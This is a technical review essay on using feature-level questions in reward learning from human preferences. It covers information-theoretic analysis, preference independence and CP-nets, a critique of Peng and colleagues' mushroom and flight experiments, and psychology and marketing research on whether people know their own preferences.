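Masked IRL uses masks to mark which features a learner can ignore. Without a mask, a learner may ask about features that don't matter, and people spend as much time on those questions as on the useful ones. Some answers can also mislead the learner, because people may give a clear answer about a feature even when its value depends on something else.

### The information in one answer

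The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of answers determines some unknown numbers, which here are the feature weights. With plenty of data, the inverse of this matrix gives the variances and covariances of the estimates. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to decide which chatbot responses people should compare. For a linear reward, one example comparison contributes

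p(1 − p) × ddᵀ,

where p is the chance that the person chooses A, d is the list of gaps between A and B on each feature, and ddᵀ is the table of products dᵢ × dⱼ. The contribution is large when the options differ a lot but the choice is hard to predict. As Shen and colleagues point out, a chess match between a world champion and a beginner shows little about either player.

Suppose mushroom A scores 1 higher than B on each of colour, shape and smell, and the person's feature weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The weighted gaps add up to 1.5, so the person chooses A 82% of the time, and p(1 − p) is 0.149. The product of any two unweighted gaps is 1, so all nine entries of the matrix are 0.149.

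That matrix has rank one, so the comparison carries information about only one combination of the weights, which here is their sum. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would also give an 82% chance of choosing A, as would weights of 0, 0 and 1.5. Repeating the question about this pair would not distinguish between these sets of weights, however many times it was asked.

For the feature comparisons, suppose the person prefers A on feature j with probability σ(θⱼdⱼ), where θⱼ is the feature's weight. Peng and colleagues' version leaves out θ, so the answers carry information about the per-feature gaps instead. The person prefers A's colour 73% of the time, A's shape 62% and A's smell 50%. Each answer depends on only one weight, so these answers add 0.197, 0.235 and 0.250 to the diagonal of the matrix and zero everywhere else.

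The table shows the approximate standard errors after 100 rounds of questions about this pair.

| Quantity | 100 example comparisons | 100 answers on each feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour weight | No estimate | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Colour weight minus smell weight | No estimate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the three weights | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The 300 answers to feature questions estimated the sum of the feature weights less precisely than 100 example comparisons did. Comparing whole options is therefore better if a learner only has to predict choices in which one option is better on every feature. Feature answers become useful when features conflict, as in a choice between a green, stinky mushroom and a brown, pleasant-smelling one. That choice depends on the difference between the colour and smell weights, and the original example comparison provides no information about that difference.

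Example comparisons on other pairs could supply this information. Three pairs with sufficiently different gaps are enough to estimate all three weights. In this model, comparing two mushrooms that differ only in colour gives exactly the same information as the colour question. The question can therefore replace such a pair when the learner doesn't have one. Two mushrooms that differ only in colour are easy to draw, but it is much harder to find two emails that differ only in tone.

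The largest entry on the diagonal, 0.250, belongs to smell, which doesn't matter to this person at all. This is correct, because evenly split answers are evidence that a weight is close to zero. But the learner needs more than one answer to detect the split, since a single choice of A's smell looks like a preference.

More answers can't reduce the Fisher information. Zhang and colleagues prove this for attribute scores trained with a squared error, and the same argument works for comparisons because each answer adds a matrix that can't lower the total in any direction. The guarantee assumes that people answer as the model predicts.

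### Answers that add little

A feature comparison gives no information when the two options match on that feature, and little when they nearly match. For small gaps, the information grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap leaves about a quarter of the information.

Very large gaps are less informative because the person's answer is easy to predict. With a feature weight of 1, the information about that weight rises from 0.197 at a gap of 1 to a peak of 0.44 at a gap of about 2.4, then falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5, where the person gives the expected answer 99% of the time.

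A feature comparison also provides little information when the answer is predictable. For example, almost everyone prefers a lower price for the same flight. If the learner assigns 99% probability to one answer, the reply provides at most 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with up to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely.

The learner usually doesn't know how much price matters compared with, say, the number of stops. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, point out that preferences about single features don't determine this. A traveller who prefers cheap flights and non-stop flights could still prefer either a cheap flight with a stop or an expensive one without.

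### Answers that mislead

People who must choose on a feature they don't care about may follow a convention instead of picking at random. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a model of comparisons that allows for this:

log-odds of choosing A = default + κ × difference in reward.

The default covers habits, the order of the options and whatever stands out. κ, which Xing calls an attention multiplier, varies from question to question. It is higher when the person pays more attention to the difference, and the choice then follows the reward more reliably. Xing applies the model to whole options, but it also fits questions about a single feature.

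Suppose a forager doesn't care about size but picks the larger mushroom 80% of the time when asked about size, because bigger seems like the sensible answer. A Bradley–Terry model has no term for this default, so it learns that size contributes 1.39 to the reward. If green contributes 1 to the forager's true reward and size contributes nothing, the forager would choose a small green mushroom over a large brown one 73% of the time, but the model predicts 40%. More answers would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate. Xing proves that comparison data alone can't, in general, separate reward, attention and defaults.

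A "no preference" option is the obvious fix, and it also saves questions, because one such answer can replace many random answers. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, a query returned 1 if A was preferred and −1 otherwise, so an indifferent user counted as preferring B. Since it is arbitrary which mushroom is B, those errors should roughly cancel out over many pairs, whereas errors from a shared belief that bigger is better would not. The simulations are therefore only a mild test of this problem. Still, it is encouraging that the full method gained most when only one of the six features mattered.

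Xing's model also suggests that a feature question could be unusually valuable when people overlook a large difference between two options. Their choices may then be almost even, as they might be if the options were about equally good, and a standard reward model can't distinguish the two cases. When choices are close to even, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better is proportional to 1/κ². If a direct question about stopovers doubled κ by drawing attention to them, a quarter as many answers would be enough. Xing didn't test feature questions, but in one data set on visual judgements, some people's choices followed the true difference six times as closely as others'.

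An incomplete feature list can also produce misleading answers. A forager might care only about freshness, which isn't on the list, in a wood where most fresh mushrooms are green. Example comparisons alone would teach the model to reward green. A colour question prevents this if the forager puts freshness aside and replies that colour doesn't matter. But a forager who treats green as a sign of freshness will reply "green", which reinforces the mistake from the example comparisons. The model will then misjudge fresh brown mushrooms and old green ones.

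Feature answers can at least show that something is missing. If a person prefers B on every listed feature but keeps choosing A, no positively weighted sum of those features can explain the choices. Either the list is incomplete or the features affect one another.

### When one feature changes the value of another

A feature question assumes that the person's preference on one feature doesn't depend on the others. The formal version of this assumption is *preferential independence*, which Boutilier and colleagues take from a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Divide the features into a group X and the remaining features Y. The group X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y,

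x₁ with y₁ is at least as good as x₂ with y₁ exactly when x₁ with y₂ is at least as good as x₂ with y₂.

In other words, changing the other features never changes the ranking within X, as long as they are the same for both options.

Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. The soup is preferentially independent of the wine, but not vice versa. No sum of a soup reward and a wine reward can describe these preferences. The soup reward cancels out when comparing two meals with the same soup, so the wine reward would have to be higher for white to match the fish soup preference and higher for red to match the vegetable soup preference.

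This diner has no single answer to "Which wine do you prefer?" because the answer depends on the soup. If 80% of the dinners in the training data come with fish soup, and the diner answers with the soup in mind, 80% of the answers will be white. The model will then predict an 80% preference for white with vegetable soup, although the diner always wants red with that soup.

In this case, the feature answers contradict each other, which signals a problem. Feature comparisons can also fail without such a contradiction. Suppose a forager's reward for a round mushroom is 3, plus 2 if it is green and 1 if it smells pleasant. The reward for a flat mushroom is 0, plus 1 if it is green and 2 if it smells pleasant.

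| Shape of both mushrooms | Reward if green and stinky | Reward if brown and pleasant | Chance of choosing the green one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| Flat | 1 | 2 | 27% |

This forager prefers green to brown, pleasant to stinky and round to flat, whatever the other features are. Each feature is preferentially independent of the rest, so the three feature questions have clear and consistent answers. But the trade-off between colour and smell depends on shape. An additive model would have to weight colour more than smell in the first row and less in the second. With equal amounts of data on the two pairs, its best prediction is 50% for both.

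The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three features matter, and the features and the preferences vary continuously, an additive utility exists exactly when every *group* of features is preferentially independent of the rest. With features that take only a few values, such as these, the condition is still necessary but may not be sufficient. Here the pair of colour and smell is not preferentially independent of the other features. Checking features one at a time would not have revealed this, so a learner also needs example comparisons that set the same two features against each other at different values of the other features.

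### Asking conditional questions

A conditional preference network (CP-net) represents preferences like the diner's. For each feature, the person first names the other features that can change their preference on it, then ranks the feature's values separately for each combination of those features' values. The diner gives one ranking of soups and two rankings of wines, one for each soup.

Boutilier and colleagues also describe someone who prefers a black jacket and black trousers, but whose choice of shirt depends on whether the two match. If they do, this person wants a red shirt, because a white one would look too plain. If they don't, this person wants a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy.

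A reward model can use the same idea by learning a separate wine reward for each soup. The question becomes "With vegetable soup, which wine would you prefer?", and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to the gap between the two conditional rewards. This requires more questions. A mushroom feature with three values needs one ranking if it is independent, three if it depends on one other feature, nine if it depends on two, and 243 if it depends on all five.

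CP-nets have no numbers, so they don't determine trade-offs between features. The CP-net for the forager whose trade-off between colour and smell depends on shape would have no links between features, because the ranking of each feature's values stays the same in every situation.

A *generalised additive* utility can describe that forager. It is still a sum, but each term can cover several features, and the terms can overlap. For the forager, the reward is

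R = R₁(colour, shape) + R₂(smell, shape).

The first term is 5 for green and round, 3 for brown and round, 1 for green and flat, and 0 for brown and flat. The second is 1 for pleasant and round, 2 for pleasant and flat, and 0 for anything stinky. Adding them gives every reward in the table.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that overlapping terms create a new problem for feature questions. Both terms include shape, so we can move value between them without changing the total. If we subtract 4 from R₁ for every round mushroom and add 4 to R₂, the forager's preferences stay the same. But R₁ is now −1 for brown and round and 0 for brown and flat, so the flat one now scores higher on R₁. A term's value therefore doesn't represent a preference by itself, and it makes no sense to train R₁ directly on answers to a vague question about colour and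 shape.

Their solution is to ask a local question while fixing the features that share a term with the ones in the question. For R₁, the question could be: "Suppose both mushrooms are stinky. Would you prefer a green, flat one or a brown, round one, all else being equal?" The forager doesn't have to think about texture, height or weight, which makes the comparison easier. According to earlier research cited in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once.

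The same paper describes a local question that measures the strength of a preference. A person chooses between a partial option, such as a neutral smell, and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best smell and a 40% chance of the worst. If the best smell has a value of 1 and the worst 0, a person who prefers the neutral smell gives it a value of at least 0.6. An ordinary feature comparison would show only that the neutral smell ranks between the other two. However, gambles are harder to understand, and the method assumes that people judge them by their expected utility.

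The learner must still ask about whole options, whichever kind of local question it uses. Local answers put the values within each term on a scale from 0 to 1, but they don't show how large each term's scale is compared with the others. Braziunas and Boutilier need up to two whole-option questions per term to find this, the same number as an ordinary additive utility needs per feature.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested local questions on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. Modeling preferences with 13 overlapping terms reduced the problem to 378 unknown values. With simulated users, 50 well-chosen local questions cut the error by at least half. But the simulation assumed that users never made mistakes and that the learner already knew the sizes of the scales. The learner also had to know which attributes belonged together, and Braziunas and Boutilier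 left finding these groups to future work.

### Learning how context changes a feature

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train a network to identify which parts of a situation affect a feature. In their stove example, distance and heat interact, so a sum of separate rewards for distance and heat can't fit. They replace the raw distance with a *calibrated feature*, a number from 0 to 1 that a network computes from the distance and the whole state of the scene. The total reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features.

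Calibrated features are trained on comparisons in which a person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove, given the context. This differs from asking which state the person prefers. Someone in a hurry may care little about the stove but can still say which position is safer. The calibrated feature captures how heat affects the importance of distance, while the feature weight captures how much the person cares about that feature in a particular task.

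The option to call the two states equal is essential here, because it lets the person show when distance stops mattering. The loss for each feature is

(λ × loss on "equal" answers + loss on the other answers) / number of answers.

Both parts use the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers set λ to 10, so a tie has ten times the weight of any other answer. They also add a small penalty on large outputs.

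After training, they kept the features fixed and learned the weights from ordinary preference queries about whole states. They compared this with networks that learned a shared representation from preferences in up to 50 training tasks. With 5 or 10 preference queries for each new task, their method's accuracy in predicting choices was 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points higher than that of the best of these baselines. The largest gain was from 65.3% to 80.2%. When all three features in a task depended on context, the gain was at most 9.8 points.

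The paper also reports that the method reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries. Neither this figure nor the 5 to 10 queries includes the questions used to learn the features, which numbered 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when three did. The baselines received the same number of queries in advance, so the comparison is fair, but the total reduction in queries depends on how often a user reuses the features.

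Suppose the method and a baseline each need 300 preparatory queries, made once and reused for every task. The method then needs 10 preference queries per task, and the baseline needs 100. For one task, the method uses 310 queries in total and the baseline uses 400, a saving of less than a quarter. For ten tasks, the totals are 400 and 1,300.

The simulated users gave fairly reliable answers. In the tests with one context-dependent feature, the researchers also assumed that the user could identify that feature. Their method could then use all 100 questions to ask about it, while the baselines had to learn the effect from general preferences. This may partly explain why the gains were larger in those tests.

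Twelve people taught a robot their preferences about two features by answering 100 questions about each. They rated the results on a scale from 4 to 28 without knowing how many answers each model was trained on.

| Answers used for training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 (the raw feature) | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

All the trained features scored significantly higher than the raw one, and using 50 answers worked significantly better than using 25. The study shows that people can answer these questions usefully, but it doesn't test the tenfold saving because it included no competing method. The instructions also told people which part of the context to focus on.

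People disagreed about how context should matter. Seven of the twelve gave broadly the same description of how heat should affect the distance from the stove, while the other five each described something different. One person wanted the robot to avoid the space above the stove even when it was off, so a rule that distance never matters near a cold stove would have been wrong for that person.

The method also had trouble learning when a feature was irrelevant. In the simulations, where heat varied continuously, randomly chosen pairs included too few situations such as a stove that was completely off, and the trained feature still rated some positions better than others in those situations. The user study, which used a few fixed levels of heat, showed no such failure.

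### Discriminative feature feedback

Research on classification offers mathematical guarantees for a related kind of feature question. In *discriminative feature feedback*, a protocol from 2018, a teacher explains why two examples belong to different classes. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, describe each round as follows:

1. A new example arrives.
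2. The learner predicts its class and points to an earlier example of that class as the reason.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class and names a feature that distinguishes the new example from the earlier one.

For example, the learner sees a horse, calls it a zebra and points to an earlier zebra. The teacher replies that the new animal is a horse because it has no stripes. The learner then adds "has stripes" to its rule for zebras.

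The theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups, each belonging to one class, and that for any two groups from different classes, some feature holds for every example in one and none in the other. Each correction therefore removes at least one whole group from a rule, so a rule needs at most m − 1 corrections, and the m rules together need at most m(m − 1).

With ten groups, the learner makes at most 90 mistakes, whether there are 20 possible features or 20 million. The number of features doesn't matter because the teacher names the right one, so the learner never has to search for it. The maximum number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of groups, and Dasgupta and Sabato prove that no algorithm can improve on that growth rate in general.

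Teachers can make mistakes, and some examples, such as the platypus, don't fit simple rules. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) allows for k such exceptions by deleting any rule that grows too long. The bound becomes m(m − 1) + mk, which still doesn't depend on the number of features.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) extends the theory beyond groups separated by single features. It allows any set of possible teachers, where a teacher is a way of labelling examples and explaining the differences between them. It defines a dimension for each set, equal to the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. For one set of teachers, the dimension is 1, but a learner that received only the labels could make an unlimited number of mistakes.

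They also found a limit when teachers make errors. In ordinary online learning, a finite dimension guarantees that some learner's error rate will eventually approach that of the best rule available. With feature feedback, only some sets of teachers with a finite dimension allow such a learner.

These guarantees don't carry over directly to preferences. A discriminating feature decides the class by itself, since an animal without stripes isn't a zebra. In a linear reward, each feature contributes only one term to a sum, and other features can outweigh it.

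Suppose a traveller accepts an extra stop if it saves more than some exact amount, and prices can take any value. If the savings keep falling close to that amount, a learner can guess wrong every time, with no limit on the number of mistakes. Asking which feature decided the choice doesn't help, because the traveller names price after choosing the cheaper flight and the number of stops after choosing the other, which tells the learner nothing beyond the choice itself.

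Noise is also a bigger problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 2 picks the worse one about 12% of the time. If each such error counts as an exception, 1,000 such comparisons contain about 120 exceptions. With ten groups, Sabato's bound then allows 1,290 mistakes, more than the number of comparisons. If examples arrive at random instead of in the worst possible order, another of Sabato's algorithms brings the mistake rate down towards the exception rate, but it still requires the groups and decisive features that preferences may lack.

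One part of the protocol could still be useful for reward models. The learner doesn't need to know the possible features in advance, so the teacher can name one that nobody had listed. The forager who cares about freshness could say so, but the reward model could use that answer only if it had a way to measure freshness.

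## How much did feature queries help in tests, and what did they cost people?

Peng and colleagues tested feature queries on simulated mushroom foragers, on simulated travellers whose preferences real people had described, and on 36 people who played the forager. In all three tests, the full method learned more from a given number of pairs than a method using only example comparisons, and the gains with mushrooms were largest when few features mattered. But the full method asks more about each pair, and the experiments don't show whether it learns more from a given amount of people's time.

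### Simulated foragers

For the mushroom task, the researchers drew six reward functions at random: two in which all six features mattered, two in which three did and two in which only one did. Simulated users then answered questions about random pairs without ever making a mistake. There were four kinds of query:

| Query | Questions per pair | Pragmatic augmentation | Also tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
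| Example comparison | 1 | No | Yes |
| Example and feature comparisons | 7 | No | Yes |
| Example comparison and description | 1, plus a description | Yes | No |
| Full method | 7, plus a description | Yes | Yes |

The user names the reward-relevant features in the description. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds and measured the probability it gave to the truly best mushroom.

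The full method needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward. Leaving out either the feature comparisons or the descriptions made it slightly worse, and example comparisons alone did worst. Peng and colleagues present these results as learning curves without stating scores, so their evidence supports a ranking of the methods better than a claim such as "half as many pairs". The error bands cover only variation between seeds, and the finding about few features is based on two reward functions of each kind.

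The method helps most when only one feature matters, which makes sense because a learner that sees only example comparisons has to discover that the other five features are irrelevant. A perfect user reveals this in the first description and then repeats it for every pair. A learner could get the same information by asking once, at the start, "Which features matter to you?" and then using only example comparisons. That would take users much less effort, but the experiment didn't test it.

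When all six features matter, a perfect user names all of them, so augmentation has nothing to swap and descriptions should make no difference. But Peng and colleagues report that both helped with all three types of reward function. Perhaps some weights happened to be zero. If the researchers drew each weight from the whole numbers from −2 to 2, there was a 74% chance that at least one of the six was zero.

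### Problems with the score

A reward model outputs rewards, so the researchers had to convert them into probabilities. They don't describe how, but a softmax is the usual choice. With a softmax, the score depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as the ranking. If two models both rank the better of two mushrooms first, one by a gap of 1 and the other by a gap of 3, the better mushroom gets a probability of 73% under the first model and 95% under the second, although both models would make the same choice.

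Some of the gain with one relevant feature may come from extra training. When a user names one feature out of six as relevant, augmentation can turn one comparison into 32, so a model trained for a fixed number of passes over the data takes up to 32 times as many steps. Longer training can raise the score by itself, because answers from users who make no mistakes keep widening the reward gaps between options.

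Counting how often the model's top choice is truly the best would avoid this problem. The count would need a rule for ties, because when only one feature matters, 243 of the 729 possible mushrooms can be equally good.

### Real descriptions of flights

The second experiment used descriptions that people had written for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). Pairs of online workers played a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received a reward function that the other couldn't see. It covered eight features: four airlines, price, number of stops, longest stop and how long before a meeting the flight arrived. Both players saw three flights, and the user described the one they wanted. In later rounds, the other player could either book a flight or ask for another description. Both players lost points for wrong bookings and earned more for correct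 ones made without help, which gave users a reason to write descriptions that would be useful in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 descriptions.

Peng and colleagues sampled 20 reward functions with their descriptions and used GPT-4 to identify the features each description mentioned. They turned each choice among three flights into two comparisons, with the best flight preferred to each of the others. The players in the original game never answered feature comparisons, so those answers must have come from the reward functions. The full method again beat example comparisons alone.

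This is a harder test of pragmatic augmentation than the mushroom task. Each weight had five possible values, one of them zero, so on average 6.4 of the eight features mattered. Some descriptions were as short as "jetblue one", which leads augmentation to treat the other seven features as irrelevant, although on average 5.6 of them matter. The full method still won, which is encouraging, but it also had error-free feature comparisons. Those could have made up for the false inferences, so the win doesn't show that the descriptions helped.

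Lin and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from what a speaker leaves out. If a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is expensive, their model infers that the airline mattered more than the price. It does not rule out that the traveller prefers cheap flights, all else being equal. The model assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like. Its accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than that of models that used the words only to identify a flight.

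### Thirty-six foragers

For the third experiment, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online, 12 for each of three query types. Participants learned to read a reward function and calculate how tasty a mushroom was. Each then answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions from the simulation. The full method again did best, especially when few features mattered. It can therefore work despite at least the mistakes that people make in this task.

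The researchers trained each model on randomly sampled responses, with up to 60 available for each reward function and query type (12 people answering five queries each). The result therefore concerns a reward function that many people share. It doesn't show how well the method learns one person's preferences from their five queries.

No group in the study compared examples and wrote descriptions without also comparing features. In the simulation, that combination did better than example comparisons alone, and it needs only one choice and a short description per pair. It may offer the most benefit for the effort of the four options.

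### Were the extra questions harder?

Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was frustrated with providing labels" from 1 to 7. The researchers also recorded how long participants took. Peng and colleagues report test statistics but no average ratings or times. With two groups of 12, dividing each t statistic by √6 gives the approximate difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. In the table, a positive number means the queries were worse than example comparisons alone.

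| Measure | Example and feature comparisons | Full method | 95% interval for the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of describing preferences | 0.94 (p = 0.02) | 0.07 (p = 0.43) | −0.78 to 0.91 |
| Frustration | 1.25 (p = 0.01) | 0.36 (p = 0.19) | −0.49 to 1.20 |
| Time taken | 0.76 (p = 0.03) | 0.10 (p = 0.41) | −0.75 to 0.94 |

Feature comparisons without descriptions were harder, more frustrating and slower. The full method showed no significant increase on any of these three measures, but this is weak evidence that it adds no burden. The interval for time includes 0.76, so the full method could have slowed people down as much as feature comparisons alone appeared to. With 12 people per group, a one-sided test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50 people per group.

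The reported degrees of freedom also don't match the study's design. Peng and colleagues describe independent t-tests with 11 degrees of freedom each, but an ordinary independent test on two groups of 12 has 22. A paired test on 12 people would have 11, but each participant answered only one type of query. (Welch's test, which allows unequal variances, gives 11 only if everyone in one group has the same score.) Recalculating with 22 doesn't change which results in the table are significant. However, the evidence that feature queries took extra time is weak, because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

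Participants also rated how accurately they could communicate the best mushroom, and neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of the group that made only example comparisons. The signs of the statistics suggest that people who compared features felt slightly better able to communicate it (p = 0.08). They may have found the extra questions annoying but worthwhile.

It's odd that the full method seemed easier than feature comparisons alone, since it adds a description to the same questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features feels more natural than giving feedback on all of them. That would explain the result if descriptions replaced some of the feature questions, but according to the study's instructions, people gave descriptions in addition to answering those questions. Perhaps people using the full method compared only the features they had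 named, which would mean far fewer questions when only one feature mattered. Or the 12 people in that group may have been quicker and more patient.

### Counting answers and minutes

The learning curves plot each method's score against the number of mushroom pairs. A person who answers seven questions about each of 30 pairs gives 210 answers, while someone who only compares whole mushrooms gives 30. A fair comparison per answer would therefore match the seven-question method's score after 10 pairs with the whole-mushroom method's score after 70.

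Feature comparisons may have no advantage on that measure. In the three-feature example from the first section, one choice between mushrooms left 53 possible sets of weights, and three feature answers then cut these to 7. Three more choices between mushrooms would have cut them to 6 or 7 if each had ruled out half of the remaining sets. Random pairs would usually rule out fewer, and pairs that rule out half can be hard to find.

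Minutes are a better measure of cost than answers, because a feature question may be quicker than choosing between two whole options. Let c be the time a person needs to read a pair and choose, f the time for each feature answer and n the number of features. Compared with an example comparison, a query with feature comparisons takes

r = 1 + n × f / c

times as long. To save time, it must do better after m pairs than example comparisons do after r × m pairs. For six features:

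| Situation | c | f | r | Example comparisons in the time of 10 full sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers take equally long | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 7 | 70 |
| A feature answer takes a fifth as long | 5 seconds | 1 second | 2.2 | 22 |
| The person first has to read two long emails | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.5 | 15 |

The times are illustrative, but the ratio in the second row matches what Raghavan and colleagues found for labelling words and documents. Feature questions look most attractive in the last row because the person has already read the emails, which is most of the work. Writing a description adds time to each query.

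The user study probably made feature questions look easier to answer than they usually would be. To choose between two mushrooms, participants had to look up a score for each feature and add up the scores, so the feature questions asked about scores they had just looked up. Someone using their own taste might choose a mushroom at a glance but have to think about whether they prefer its texture.

A fair test would plot accuracy against the total minutes people spent, including time on instructions and descriptions. It would train every method for the same number of steps and score each on choices between whole options that it hadn't seen. Peng and colleagues recorded the total time per person, so their data could support a rough version of this comparison.

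### Do people know their own feature preferences?

Participants in the foraging and booking experiments applied reward functions that researchers had given them, so the results show that people can express preferences they already know, but not that they know their own.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case for doubting that people can report what drives their preferences. It describes a study that asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

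In another experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had people read a job applicant's file and judge her on four qualities. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, and calculated how much each fact changed the average judgement. They then asked the readers how each fact had influenced them, and asked observers who had not seen the file to guess what effect such facts would have.

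| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers accurately reported what had influenced them only when they judged intelligence. For every judgement, their reports closely matched the guesses of people who hadn't made that judgement. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices using shared theories about what usually influences such choices. If so, a reward model trained on stated reasons may learn what people believe ought to matter.

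This result calls for caution because each correlation covers only five facts and is therefore very imprecise. The true effects are also averages over many readers, so they can't show whether any individual was right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more. The second point matters for feature-importance queries because they ask only for the most influential feature, which a person can identify without noticing the smaller influences.

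The three uses of feature answers also depend on self-knowledge to different degrees. In a feature comparison, people can say which colour they prefer without knowing what caused their last choice, but they need to know this to answer a feature-importance query. Pragmatic augmentation requires even more self-knowledge, because people must name everything that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is therefore a bigger problem for augmentation than for feature comparisons.

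Later researchers disagree about how much people can know about their own minds. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that much of the mind, including processes involved in attitudes, is inaccessible to consciousness. Newell and Shanks (2014) dispute this in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, and a commentary printed with their review welcomes it as a corrective to exaggerated claims about the unconscious.

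Nisbett and Wilson suggested testing whether people's reports of their own weights are more accurate than someone else's guesses. Morris and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test in their study of homes and films. They showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about that person's weights. For homes, the observers' guesses had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the best-fitting weights, compared with 0.80 for the reports of the people who had made the choices. For films, the correlations were about 0.32 and 0.57. People therefore knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't work out from seeing those choices.

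This surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the correlation for homes, their average answer was 0.44. The task may have favoured accurate reports, though, because Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and varied a fixed set of visible attributes. A feature query has similar advantages, since it lists the features and can come straight after the choice. But no list of features would include an option's position on the table, so feature queries wouldn't have revealed why people chose the stockings they did.

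A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. For each of 471 people, it compared the food attribute they ranked highest with the one that seemed to matter most in their choices. The two matched for 12.9% of people, and random guessing among the nine attributes would match about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, compared with 100 in Morris and colleagues' study. That is very little data for estimating nine weights, so many of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates rather than in what people reported.

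### Stated importance in marketing research

Marketing researchers use a more practical test, checking whether people's answers about attributes predict their choices. In *conjoint analysis*, a researcher shows people whole products, such as cameras with different prices and zoom lenses, and infers each attribute's importance from their ratings or choices. This resembles learning a reward from example comparisons. In the *self-explicated* approach, the researcher asks people directly how good each attribute's possible values are and how much each attribute matters.

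Srinivasan and Park (1997), in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach*, first asked people directly about all the attributes. They then used conjoint analysis, which relies on judgements of whole products, to study the attributes that mattered most to each person. The direct answers alone predicted preferences slightly better than the two methods combined, although the difference was not significant.

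Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) improved the direct questions in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*. People divide a fixed number of points between two attributes according to their importance, and a program picks each new pair to be as informative as possible. In tests on digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14, they found that this method predicted people's later choices significantly better than two adaptive forms of conjoint analysis, and better than the older kind of direct question. Their 2007 working paper reports a 35% to 52% improvement in correctly predicted top choices in the camera study.

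These results are among the most encouraging for feature-level questions because people answered according to their own preferences and the researchers checked the answers against choices. However, the questions were closer to feature-importance queries than to feature comparisons. Almost everyone wants a camera with a longer battery life, but people differ in how much battery life they would give up for a lower price. Dividing points between the two attributes measures that tradeoff directly.

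### Can the questions change the preference?

Even if people can answer questions about features, the questions might change what they choose next. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlation with the experts' rankings as 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons and 0.55 for the others.

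Wilson and Schooler's second study is closer to feature comparisons. In it, 243 students chose college courses, after some had analysed their reasons and others had rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. If feature questions also make options seem more alike, people's later choices will become noisier, and the reward model will learn smaller differences than it should.

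But a reward model is supposed to learn what the user likes, which may differ from what experts like. According to the MIT Press Reader, the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave. Most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, when they may have forgotten some of the flavours. Five students who gave reasons after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

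The same article describes studies in which people chose between cars and rated how important each attribute was. Most chose the car their own ratings favoured, whether they decided immediately, after thinking or after a distraction. This suggests that preferences between such products are fairly stable, at least when the attributes are explicit.

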